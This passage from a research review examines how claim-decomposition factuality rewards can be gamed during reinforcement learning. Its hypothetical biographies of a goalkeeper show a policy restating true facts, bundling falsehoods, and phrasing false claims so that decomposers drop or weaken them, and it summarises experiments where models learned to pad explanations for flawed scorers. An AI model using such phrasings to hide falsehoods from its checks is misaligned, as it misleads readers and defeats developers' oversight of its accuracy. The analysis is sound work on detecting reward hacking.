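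The audit by Amatya and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their annotators required the evidence to support every part of a claim, including names, dates and numbers. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. VeriScore was too strict on these claims far more often than it was too lenient. However, the audit covered claims of all kinds, so if compound claims were rare, leniency towards them would barely affect the 97%.

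### The claim length that suits a verifier

Merging can also be deliberate, because some verifiers do better with several facts at once. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* investigated this with a numerical measure of atomicity:

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

A claim with one proposition has an atomicity of 0, a claim with two has 1, and a claim with four, such as the packed sentence about Halvik's memoir, has 2. A higher number means a coarser claim. Fragments that are partly trivial, such as the claim that a book exists, have an atomicity of −1.

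The researchers started with single facts that human annotators had extracted from biographies by ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, a search-based chatbot. They repeatedly merged these in pairs to make claims containing 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts. A merged claim counted as true only if all its facts were true. For each length, they measured the verifier's confidence, defined as the absolute difference between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". Across their experiments, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88.

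Each verifier was most confident at a particular number of facts per claim. With retrieved evidence, that number was one for Llama-3-8B, two for an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and four for a T5 model fine-tuned for fact-checking. FActScore's prompt, which aims for one fact per claim, therefore suits only Llama-3-8B among these verifiers.

To match the claims to the verifier, the researchers trained a small network called DyDecomp. It starts with the whole text and repeatedly decides whether to split a claim or leave it alone. If it chooses to split, a language model divides the claim in two. DyDecomp's reward for the step is

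(average confidence in the new claims) − (confidence in the old claim).

If the verifier's confidence were 0.5 in a claim and 0.7 and 0.6 in its halves, the reward for splitting the claim would be 0.15. DyDecomp processes the coarsest claims first and stops once it has left every remaining claim unsplit.

Compared with four fixed prompts, DyDecomp raised confidence by an average of 0.07 on claims with two or four facts. It also raised accuracy by an average of 0.12, but only on the Perplexity AI claims. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B with retrieved evidence, the setup most like a factuality reward.

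| Claims | Best fixed prompt | DyDecomp |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity AI, two facts | 0.680 | 0.753 |
| Perplexity AI, four facts | 0.601 | 0.664 |
| ChatGPT, two facts | 0.815 | 0.758 |
| ChatGPT, four facts | 0.887 | 0.652 |

On the ChatGPT claims with four facts, DyDecomp produced higher verifier confidence than any fixed prompt, but much lower accuracy. The paper acknowledges that training can raise confidence without improving accuracy and attributes this to the verifier's limits.

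Another possible explanation is that DyDecomp's longer claims made the verifier reject less often, which helps when most claims are true and hurts when most are false. Other results in the paper suggest this. When the verifier had worked examples in its prompt but no retrieved evidence, all four fixed prompts scored exactly 0.835 on the four-fact ChatGPT claims, and three scored exactly 0.392 on the Perplexity AI ones. A verifier that rejected every claim would produce these identical scores if 83.5% of the ChatGPT claims and 39.2% of the Perplexity AI claims were false.

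A later test fits this explanation. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* ran DyDecomp, which produced an average of 1.7 claims per answer, on long Microsoft Copilot answers. The verifier accepted 94% of the supported answers but rejected just 8% of the unsupported ones. The paper's own decomposer produced about 31 claims per answer, and its verifier accepted 61% of the supported answers and rejected 50% of the unsupported ones. The paper argues that a search based on a long claim is less likely to find evidence against one of the claim's details. But the two systems used different verifiers, so claim length may not explain the whole difference.

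The same paper found that a decomposer learns to split sentences into fewer claims when its training rewards only correct formatting and the verifier's performance. On one dataset, the average fell from 2.0 to 1.5 claims per sentence while macro-F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7, but on another dataset macro-F1 fell from 68.6 to 64.9. Developers who tune a decomposer to suit its verifier could therefore cause it to merge claims in ways that a policy later exploits.

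### Whether finer splitting solves the problem

The natural remedy for merged claims is to split every sentence as far as possible. Splitting the sentence about Halvik's memoir into four claims would bring precision back to 0.60. Some evidence from work on rubrics supports this approach. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that breaking broad criteria into narrower ones and removing redundant ones made language-model judges more accurate.

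Without such a filter, finer splitting also adds trivial claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* gives an example in which FActScore's prompt extracted "1942 is a year" from Harrison Ford's date of birth. If each of the four falsehoods about Halvik added one such claim, precision would be 10/14, or 0.71, which is below the 0.86 from packing but well above 0.60.

The penalty for a single error also shrinks, as in the plastic bag example. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* compares four ways of splitting two sentences about the tennis player Gabriela Sabatini into claims. The sentences cover her retirement, her design work and a foundation she set up. Suppose everything in them is true except that the foundation supports sports programmes.

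| Decomposition | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| FActScore | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| WiCE method | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
| Method based on Russell's philosophy | 10 of 11 | 0.91 |

Scoring each part separately lets easy successes make up for important failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this problem in rubric rewards, where an answer that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. As an alternative, it considers deliberately bundling criteria so that an answer earns credit only if it meets all of them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) also warns that splitting into the smallest possible units weakens the training signal, and recommends the "smallest meaningful unit" instead.

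Splitting can also lose the connection between the parts, as it did with music and dopamine. Suppose the policy wrote that Halvik played for Fjordby in Denmark. One web page might confirm that he played for Fjordby, and another that he worked in Denmark, where he coached. Both claims would pass, even though he never played in Denmark. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) calls this patchwork aggregation, where each document supports one part of a claim but the documents together do not describe a single coherent situation.

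In their experiments, forcing claims into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how reduced accuracy by as much as 27.6 percentage points. The largest drop, from 88.7% to 61.1%, was for Gemma2-9B on short claims. The same model reached 93.3% when it split the claims into atomic facts instead, so the drop came from the fixed slots rather than from splitting the claims.

Even a flexible decomposer can attach an item in a list to the wrong relationship. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* includes two examples. In the first, an ambiguous sentence stated that the footballer Mauro Icardi played for Galatasaray, on loan from Paris Saint-Germain, and for the Argentina national team. The decomposer produced the claim that Icardi was on loan from the national team, and the verifier accepted it. In the second, VeriScore mixed up Harrison Ford's parents and described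 his father as a former radio actress named Dorothy.

Dey and Collomosse repair broken connections by checking the evidence against the full claim after checking its parts. Where the fixed slots had reduced accuracy, this recovered 53.2% of the loss. A factuality reward could do the same by judging each whole sentence as well as its claims. The developer would then have to decide how much reward to give a partly true sentence, which is again the choice between strict and lenient verdicts.

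## False content that never reaches the claim list

A compound sentence can reduce the penalty for a falsehood, but the falsehood still appears on the claim list. The policy gains more if the false content reaches the reader but produces no claim. The decomposer might filter the sentence out, replace it with a weaker, true statement, or split it into true parts and omit the false connection between them.

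### Filtering out opinion, speculation and ambiguity

Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's decomposer, filters text twice before it extracts anything. In the first stage, a language model removes unverifiable content. One answer stated that an explosion can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. Claimify removed the opinion and kept the number. It dropped a whole sentence saying a treatment "could revolutionize transplantation", because "could" marks speculation.

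In the second stage, the model checks the sentence for ambiguity by deciding whether readers who knew the question and the preceding text would probably agree on what it means. If they would not, Claimify discards the entire sentence, even when parts of it are clear.

A blog post about Microsoft's *Claimify* system discusses an answer about challenges in emerging markets that used flooding in Derna, Libya, as an example. One sentence in the answer reported a U.N. finding that contaminated water had made many residents ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". The context made clear which water and residents the sentence meant, but not whether the U.N. or the writer had drawn the conclusion about water management. Claimify therefore discarded the whole sentence, including the clear statement about illness.

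This caution makes sense in fact-checking, because a system that guesses the wrong reading may mark a true statement false or a false one true. Claimify also labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated", so a human fact-checker knows to look at it. A reward computed from S and T doesn't use that label, so a discarded sentence affects the score as if the policy had never written it.

The ambiguity rule removes little from ordinary text. Of the 6,490 sentences in the Copilot answers, Metropolitansky and Larson classed 8% as invalid, mostly because they were fragments, introductions or references. Excluding both those and the ambiguous sentences left 5,900, or 91%, so ambiguity alone accounted for only about one sentence in a hundred. But Copilot had nothing to gain from ambiguity. Suppose a policy trained with Claimify wrote this:

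> Joren Halvik was a goalkeeper from Bergen. He was born in 1971 and stood 1.93 metres tall. He played for Fjordby and coached in Denmark. Team-mates recalled the two league titles and the player-of-the-year award he won as captain of Norway, highlighting his importance to the game. He may also have written a memoir.

If Claimify treated the fourth sentence like the one about Derna, it would discard the captaincy, the titles and the award together. It would also drop the memoir as speculation, leaving six true claims on the list and a precision of 1.00.

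The policy couldn't rely on this wording, though. In a similar sentence about Islamic calligraphy, Claimify removed the closing phrase about "reflecting the diversity and creativity of Islamic civilization" as interpretation but kept the rest. A policy would benefit only if training found phrasings that led Claimify to discard the whole sentence fairly often.

Microsoft describes Claimify as a research tool, but other decomposers also filter text, and some are used in factuality training. VeriScore, which extracts the claims for the reward described earlier, found claims in 40% of the Copilot sentences, while SAFE found them in 99%. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* builds its training data partly with a claim-extraction prompt that excludes judgements and opinions and allows the extractor to return no claims.

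### When a statement is worth hiding

A policy can gain from hiding a statement even if the statement might be true. Suppose S of the T claims on the list are true, and the policy adds a statement that has probability p of being true. Written plainly, the statement adds one claim to the list and changes the expected precision from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1), which is an improvement only if p is greater than S/T. Any statement with p below S/T therefore has a higher expected score when it is written in a form that the decomposer drops.

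The same calculation gives a different threshold for each reward. The table uses K = 26 and a weight of 0.1 on the logarithmic term.

| Reward | Threshold with 6 of 10 claims supported | Threshold with 9 of 10 supported |
|---|---|---|
| S/T | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| S/(T + 1) | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| S/(T + 1) + 0.1·log(1 + S) | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| F1@26 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

When the reward is plain precision, a mostly accurate policy can raise its score by keeping any statement with less than a 90% chance of being true out of the claim list. F1@26 also penalizes having too few supported claims, so leaving a statement off the list raises the score only if the statement is probably false.

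Leaving an unlikely statement out of the answer would improve these scores as much as keeping it off the claim list, and would be better for the reader. But another term in the reward may favour including the statement. For example, a judge that compares whole answers for helpfulness may prefer a biography with honours to one without them. The policy would then earn the highest reward by keeping the honours in the answer but off the claim list.

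Some hedging is also honest. A model that is unsure should write something like "He may have written a memoir", which warns the reader that the claim is uncertain. The sentence about Halvik's team-mates gives no such warning, but a filter that drops both sentences treats them as equally harmless.

### Claims weaker than the original statement

A decomposer can also miss a false statement even if it lists a claim for every sentence. If the policy wrote that Joren Halvik was the first Norwegian to coach in Denmark, the decomposer might list only "Joren Halvik coached in Denmark". The verifier would correctly accept that claim even if another Norwegian had coached there before him.

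When the verdicts are correct, this kind of weakening can help the policy but never hurt it. Anything that follows from a true statement is also true, and a weaker version of a false statement may be true, so S stays the same or rises while T doesn't change. The usual faithfulness test doesn't catch the problem because it checks whether the answer entails the claim, and an answer entails weaker versions of its own statements. VeriScore's high entailment rate on the Copilot answers is therefore not evidence that it preserves the full strength of a statement.

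The earlier example of the two Millers shows how a fact-checker can match a weaker claim to the wrong evidence. As Metropolitansky and Larson present it, the original sentence about Donald Trump's immigration policies is also true, so the verdict on the shortened claim is right for the wrong reason. If an answer had attributed the policies to a Miller who had nothing to do with them, the checker could have matched the claim that Miller "has been described as an architect" to the same page about a building architect and given it the same credit.

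Attribution can disappear in a similar way. Microsoft tested a simple extraction prompt on the sentence about Derna, and one extracted claim was that contaminated water made many residents ill, with no mention of the U.N. That claim could be true even if the U.N. had never investigated. A policy could therefore attach an invented source to an accurate fact, and a verifier would check only the fact.

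Lost context can also work against the policy. Microsoft gives the example of a sentence saying that the World Trade Organization supports trade barriers when member countries fail to meet their obligations. If the extracted claim omits that condition, a fact-checker would probably reject it, because most evidence shows the organisation trying to reduce barriers.

In their DnDScore experiments, Wanner and colleagues found FActScore both accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. It accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper", but rejected the claim once it named Nikole Hannah-Jones and Wesleyan University. It also accepted that "the sitcom" featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor, but rejected the claim when it named *The Matt Payne Show*. Overall, however, adding context changed more verdicts from false to true (16.25%) than from true to false (3.26%).

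This seems to conflict with the earlier test on Copilot answers, in which missing context raised scores more often than it lowered them. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of context that was missing. Many of the short claims in Wanner and colleagues' experiment contained pronouns, and a true claim often lacks support when a name is missing. Almost half of the changes from false to true involved replacing a pronoun. The decomposers in the Copilot test had already tried to make their claims stand alone, but a missing qualifier can still let a false statement pass.

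Replacing pronouns is also the easier part of the task. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works related to formal methods for fact-checking and found none that formally specified how to write a claim in checkable form. They note that decontextualisation identifies who or what a claim is about, but not its quantity, period, population or measure.

### True parts with a false connection

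An answer can also be false when every claim on its list is true and self-contained. If the policy wrote that Halvik coached in Denmark before he played for Fjordby, a decomposer might list the coaching and the playing as separate claims. Neither claim would include the false order, so the precision score would not count the error.

#### Two people in one biography

Chiang and Lee demonstrated this problem early on. They collected 500 names that each belonged to several people on Wikipedia, and had language models write a biography for each name from retrieved passages. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football coach. Each fact in the paragraph is true of one man or the other according to Wikipedia, so the paragraph scores 100% on FActScore even though it describes no real person.

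The corrected metric, D-FActScore, groups facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then matches each group to one Wikipedia page and checks the group's facts against only that page. Human annotators applied both metrics to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
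| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually made clear that it was describing several people. Llama tended to blend them into one, but it copied accurately from the passages, so FActScore ranked it above Tulu. D-FActScore ranked Tulu above Llama. A reward based on FActScore could therefore favour accurate copying over telling people apart.

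The prompts made such mixtures more likely than usual, because every name was ambiguous and the retrieved passages could describe several people. But nobody told the models to exploit the metric, and they produced the mixtures without being rewarded for them.

#### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of deliberately false accounts. Its 1,303 items are based on summaries of books and television episodes. In one true story, Mike's violence comes before a breakup and Amy's outing with John. The false version puts the outing first, so that the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

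To create these accounts, GPT-4o-mini divided each summary into events in chronological order. A program shuffled the events, and the model wrote them up in the new order as a continuous story. Zheng and colleagues measured the shuffling as the share of event pairs whose order had changed:

shuffle degree = (number of reversed pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where n is the number of events. Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives a shuffle degree of 0.10. The easiest accounts to detect had a shuffle degree between 0.80 and 0.90, and the hardest had one between 0.05 and 0.15. When human annotators checked 200 false accounts, they found that at least 96% at each level had changed the meaning of the original, and at least 98% had kept its core events intact.

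The next table shows how well several evaluators separated true summaries from false ones. The measure, AUC-ROC, is the chance that an evaluator scores a random true summary above a random false one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Evaluator | What it judges | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Each fact separately | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | Each sentence separately | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
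| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | Each fact, and the order of events | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore performed at chance, as expected of a method that never compares one fact with another. The whole-text judge's low score is more surprising, because its input included the order of events. Both methods ran on GPT-4o-mini, so decomposition lowered the score by about 14 points with the same model, but avoiding decomposition did not come close to solving the problem.

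DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' own method, separates events from lasting attributes, such as an octopus having three hearts. It multiplies the share of supported events by a score for their order, then averages the result with the share of supported attributes, weighting each by its number of facts. Suppose an answer has four events and six attributes, all true, but two neighbouring events are swapped. One of the six event pairs is then in the wrong order, so the order score is 5/6 and the overall score is 0.4 × 5/6 + 0.6, or 0.93. FActScore would give 1.00.

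MontageLie covers only fictional stories in English that a language model rewrote. It also tests only the order of events, though a false order can imply a false cause. Chiang and Lee's example of a purely causal error is the statement that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and neither is an event, so checking the order of events would not catch the error.

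### Fixed text and text from training

All the evidence for these three routes comes from fixed text, and no study discussed here tracks whether any of them becomes more common during training. Claimify discarded clear statements from existing Copilot answers, some claims extracted from existing biographies passed only because they lacked context, and off-the-shelf chat models blended people with the same name. The reordered stories are weaker evidence about what models do, because researchers instructed a model to write them.

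Chen and colleagues found that training with a reward for factuality alone produced much shorter and less detailed answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that reduced their errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. In both cases the policy left content out of the answer itself, so no false statement in that content reached the reader.

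In an early run, Chen and colleagues also saw less relevant answers. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were "not readily available", then listed many correct facts about immigration law. These extra facts earned credit, but they were true and were included in the claim list.

If the claim count falls, a developer who tracks only T cannot tell whether the policy is writing shorter answers that leave out doubtful statements or phrasing those statements so that the decomposer drops them.

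### Putting context back into claims

The most direct way to repair a weakened claim is to restore what it lost. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trains a decomposer to do this, partly by having a language model score each claim against a checklist. A claim scores zero unless it is one complete sentence with one verifiable proposition. A claim that meets this requirement gets 0.40 if a reader could use it alone to find the right evidence, another 0.30 if it names things explicitly, 0.15 if it includes the necessary qualifiers, and 0.15 if it adds nothing that isn't in the source text. The score for the list is the geometric mean of the claims' scores.

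These weights penalise a decomposer only lightly for dropping a qualifier. If one claim in a perfect list of six lost a qualifier and failed only that test, the list's score would fall from 1.00 to about 0.97. The checklist also scores only the claims on the list, so it can't penalise the decomposer for leaving a claim out.

Adding context makes claims longer, which again raises the question of how to judge a claim with several parts. It also makes claims more alike. In Wanner and colleagues' experiments, Core kept an average of 24.0 of the original claims per biography, but only 20.9 after a language model had added context to them.

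The added context can also be wrong. A claim that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career was true, but the rewritten version gave him another wrestler's real name, and FActScore rejected it. Claimify puts inferred context in square brackets, so a verifier can at least see which words were not in the original sentence.

### Judging claims in their context

DnDScore gives the verifier a short claim, a long one, and the source document. It prompts the verifier to judge the short claim and use the long one only as context. The verifier correctly accepted the claim about Fuerza Guerrera despite the wrong name, and it rejected the misleading short claims about Hannah-Jones and the sitcom.

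The same biographies scored 33.0% with FActScore on short claims from the finest decomposer, and between 41.5% and 61.5% with DnDScore, depending on how Wanner and colleagues produced the claims and their context. In a direct comparison on one set of short claims, DnDScore changed 16.50% of the verdicts from false to true and 0.48% from true to false, so it mostly restores credit to rejected claims. Wanner and colleagues compared the verdicts with one another and examined individual cases, which doesn't establish how many of the new verdicts are right.

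DnDScore would have another weakness if used as a reward. Suppose the short claim is "He coached in Denmark", the long version is "Joren Halvik, the former Norway captain, coached in Denmark", and Halvik never captained Norway. The verifier should accept the short claim, so the reward would not penalize the false captaincy unless it is listed as a separate claim. Dey and Collomosse describe a similar limit in their fact-checking system, where a later verifier can't reconstruct a person or relationship that the extractor never selected.

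Fixes for false connections are more specialised. D-FActScore handles mistaken identity, but it needs sources that a program can sort by person, which is easy with Wikipedia pages but hard with general search results. Its automatic version also scored Llama's biographies too high, at 86.4% compared with 78.4% from human annotators. DoveScore needs a source with a clear sequence of events, which separate web searches for each claim may not provide.

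A developer could instead check the whole answer at once. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* takes this approach. No filter can remove a sentence before the check, and the verifier can compare statements with one another. The method also processes two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore reward in the same time. However, its verifier receives only eight retrieved passages for the entire answer, while the paper's VeriScore baseline retrieves four shorter passages for every claim. A false detail passes if none of the eight passages contradicts it. The MontageLie results also suggest that a verifier can miss false connections even when it has the complete source.

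### Charging for silence

If a policy can raise its score by hiding false statements in sentences that yield no claims, the developer can penalize those sentences. One way is to count each of them as an unsupported claim. The evasive Halvik biography has six supported claims and two sentences that yield none, so its precision would fall from 1.00 to 6/8, or 0.75. That is still above the 0.60 given to the original biography, which contained the same falsehoods stated openly. Counting each such sentence as two unsupported claims would lower the score to 6/10, or 0.60, but the policy could then put all four falsehoods into a single ambiguous sentence and get 0.75 again.

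Such a penalty would also apply to much ordinary writing. Annotators found a factual claim in only 63% of the Copilot sentences that Metropolitansky and Larson used for their coverage test. Even an error-free decomposer would therefore return no claims for more than a third of them, including advice, introductions and admissions of uncertainty. A policy could avoid the penalty by adding a trivial fact to each of these sentences, which would also increase S.

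*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* tested a related remedy, rewarding the policy for making more claims. The answers became longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three factuality benchmarks named in the comparison. The paper also tried rewarding answers that a judge rated more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. The judge seems to have kept choosing the trained model's shorter answers, possibly because the original model's long ones contained so many hallucinations.

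A narrower penalty could apply only to sentences that Claimify labels as ambiguous. Ordinary answers contain few of these, so most would lose little reward, and a policy could avoid the penalty by writing clearly. It could also avoid the penalty by rewording doubtful statements as speculation, which Claimify drops before it checks for ambiguity. Penalising speculation too would prevent this, but it would also penalise a model for telling the reader that it is unsure.

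## How reinforcement learning selects phrasings that decompose favourably

A policy can learn to use any of these phrasings without representing the decomposer. If a style scores higher because the decomposer mishandles it, training will make that style more common.

### One training step

Suppose the policy writes four biographies of Joren Halvik for the same prompt. All four assert the same ten propositions, six of them true, so each should score 0.600. They differ only in style, but in three of them the decomposer makes one of the errors from the earlier table. The reward is plain precision, and each biography's advantage is its score minus the group mean of 0.662.

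| Style | S/T | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentences | 6/10 | 0.600 | −0.062 |
| Four true propositions restated | 10/14 | 0.714 | +0.052 |
| Two falsehoods bundled into one claim | 6/9 | 0.667 | +0.005 |
| One falsehood worded so that the decomposer misses it | 6/9 | 0.667 | +0.005 |

Training makes the plain version less likely and the other three more likely, although all four are equally accurate. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so their effects roughly cancel for anything that all four answers contain, which here includes every fact and every falsehood. The step therefore mostly changes how the policy writes and barely changes how likely it is to claim that Halvik captained Norway.

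A biography that simply left out the memoir would also have scored 6/9, so the step rewards deleting a falsehood and disguising it equally.

Each advantage also depends on the other responses in the group. *Baichuan-M3* clusters claims with similar meanings and keeps one from each cluster, which removes the gain from paraphrasing. If a filter like this returned the restated biography's score to 0.600, the group's mean would fall to 0.633. The advantages of the biographies with bundled and missed falsehoods would then rise from +0.005 to +0.033, so blocking the highest-scoring exploit would make training favour the remaining ones more strongly.

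### What an exploit needs in order to spread

The policy must already produce the style occasionally, because training can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. If 1% of biographies restate their facts, about 4% of groups of four will include one. A long run contains thousands of groups, so the style will appear many times.

Starting frequency matters even more when the developer penalises the policy for drifting from the original model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the standard result for the best policy under such a penalty:

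new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, the restated biography's advantage of 0.114 over the plain one multiplies its relative odds by about 10. A style that starts at odds of 1 to 50 against plain writing would reach about 1 to 5, but one that starts at one in a million would remain very rare.

The decomposer must also make the same mistake across many prompts. If it misses a falsehood in one biography of Halvik but catches falsehoods worded the same way in responses to other prompts, training on those prompts will discourage the wording.

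Finally, the gain has to outweigh any penalty for the style. In the reward of Chen and colleagues, bundling two falsehoods adds 0.055 to the main term, and a favourable judgement of the whole answer adds 0.1. Bundling therefore raises the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of a favourable judgement by more than 55 percentage points. Restating four truths, as calculated earlier, adds more than losing the favourable judgement would remove. Amatya and colleagues also found that the judge's term contributed little to the reward, so true claims that don't address the question were rewarded as much as relevant ones.

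Noise in the scores can hide a small gain from phrasing. Suppose repeated scores of one answer have a standard deviation of 0.05, and a phrasing adds 0.01 on average. In a single comparison, an answer with that phrasing would outscore an equally accurate plain answer only about 56% of the time. The advantage would emerge over many prompts, but a short training run might end before it does.

Changes in phrasing also compete with improvements in accuracy, and are often easier to make. The policy can restate Halvik's birth year in any biography that gives it, but replacing an invented award with a real one takes knowledge it may not have. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem, in which developers add an easy reward, such as one for brevity, to a harder one for correctness. In its simplified model, one action always earns the easy reward and another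 usually earns the hard one. Training converges on the easy action from any starting point. In one example, the policy initially chooses the harder action 45% of the time and the easy one 5%. Training first favours the harder action but later shifts to the easy one.

Their experiments on mathematics showed the same pattern. When they added a brevity reward to the correctness reward, Qwen3-4B solved 22% of problems within four attempts. When they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, it solved 58%. Factual precision is a single score, not a sum of two rewards, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. But a policy can raise precision either by getting more facts right or by choosing phrasing that scores better, and changing the phrasing may be more reliable.

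### Random and systematic errors

An error is random if it is equally likely whatever the policy writes, and systematic if its likelihood depends on the wording or content. Several experiments suggest that training tolerates a good deal of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) randomly changed the verdicts in a task scored by unit tests (programs that check code). The model's peak score was 0.892 with 5% of good answers rejected and 5% of bad ones accepted, and 0.869 with both rates at 30%. At 50%, where the verdicts carried no information about correctness, the peak was still 0.781, only about 0.11 lower than at 5%. Most settings were run only once.

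*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of random and systematic errors. It uses a task where a program can calculate the true quality of every answer. In this task, an access-control system allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. A model with 4 billion parameters explains each decision in two to four sentences, and a program lists the features that the explanation cites.

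Because the system has only 124,416 possible inputs, the researchers could work out which features determined each decision. Their exact score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a complete reason that the explanation includes). They then trained the same model with various faulty scorers and recorded the exact score without using it in training.

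#### Selection error

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each scorer's selection error, which is how often it gives the worse of two texts the higher score when their true quality is known. A tie counts as half an error. They tested the scorers on explanations that were faithful, incomplete, padded with every feature, or wrong in other ways.

A plain version of the Halvik biography with seven true propositions out of ten scores 0.700. The restated version has only six true propositions out of ten but scores 0.714, so a scorer comparing the two ranks the less accurate one higher.

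Scoring mistakes that leave the ranking unchanged do not add to selection error. One scorer used outdated access rules and gave average scores of 0.62 and 0.46 late in two training runs. The true scores reached 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as in training with the exact scorer. The outdated scorer's scores were too low, but they mostly ranked the explanations correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on that ranking.

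#### Results of training

The next table compares the exact scorer with two that ignored padding and three with random extraction errors. The random errors changed whether the scorer treated each feature as cited, so they resemble a decomposer that drops and adds claims by chance. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where two figures appear, they are from separate runs.

| Scorer | Selection error | True score after 150 steps | Features cited, early to late |
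|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Random errors, 5% | 0.043 | 0.821 | 4.7 to 3.8 |
| Random errors, 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
| Random errors, 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 | 5.1 to 4.5 |

The sufficiency scorer measures whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so adding irrelevant features never lowers the score. By the end of the first sufficiency run, the scorer gave 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features, only three of which mattered. It received 1.00 from the sufficiency scorer and 0.55 from the exact scorer.

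As the padding increased, the explanations shrank from about 65 words to 57 in the first run and from 68 to 58 in the second. A developer who monitored only length would have missed the padding.

Random errors did not cause padding, but at error rates of 15% and 30% the model ended below its starting quality, about as low as with the sufficiency scorer. At 5% it still learned almost as much as with the exact scorer. The noisy scorers gave low scores late in training, between 0.35 and 0.52, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong, whereas the sufficiency scorer gave near-perfect scores.

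Arunkumar and colleagues summarised the damage, meaning the true score lost relative to exact training, with a formula:

damage ≈ b × s × u

Here, s is the selection error on the training tasks, and u is the share of training steps in which the scores differed within the group. The best fit for b was 1.81 for scorers that overestimated quality and 0.77 for those that underestimated it, so the same selection error did more than twice as much damage when the scorer overestimated quality.

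#### What replicated

They rewrote the training code for different hardware and repeated the experiment with several configurations and two models. The sufficiency scorer reduced true quality in all ten new comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. It again overestimated quality, by 0.14 to 0.24.

The size of the loss did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The values of b fell to 0.57 and 0.18, although the generous scorers still had the larger value. Tests ruled out several technical explanations for the difference, including numerical precision, and its cause remains unknown. Random errors also did less harm in the new runs, with losses of at most 0.024 at error rates of 5% and 15%, and about 0.07 at 30%.

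Phi-3.5-mini, a weak model, lost only 0.017 at first, which is indistinguishable from zero, but lost 0.087 after more preliminary training made it better at the task. Arunkumar and colleagues also used 14 real access-control policies, nine for training and five for testing. No scorer did measurable damage there. The task was so easy that even the exact scorer gave every answer in the group the same score in 85 of 150 steps, so the model had nothing to learn from in those steps.

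#### Distance from factuality training

These runs are good evidence that a policy can discover padding without being shown how, but the task is very different from writing biographies. It has only ten possible features, while a biography can make any number of claims, and it requires no web search or knowledge of the world. The sufficiency scorer also received a correct list of cited features, and the fault was in its formula, so the runs don't show a policy learning to exploit extraction errors.

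One other run was closer to using a prompted decomposer, because a language model, Claude Haiku, replaced the program that listed the cited features. The policy did not exploit Haiku, and the true score reached 0.865. This was a single run with a short list of possible features, so it is weak evidence about decomposers that handle long factual answers, but it does show that a language-model extractor need not lead to reward hacking.

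### Why an error rate predicts so little

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added specific errors to an arithmetic verifier. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one.

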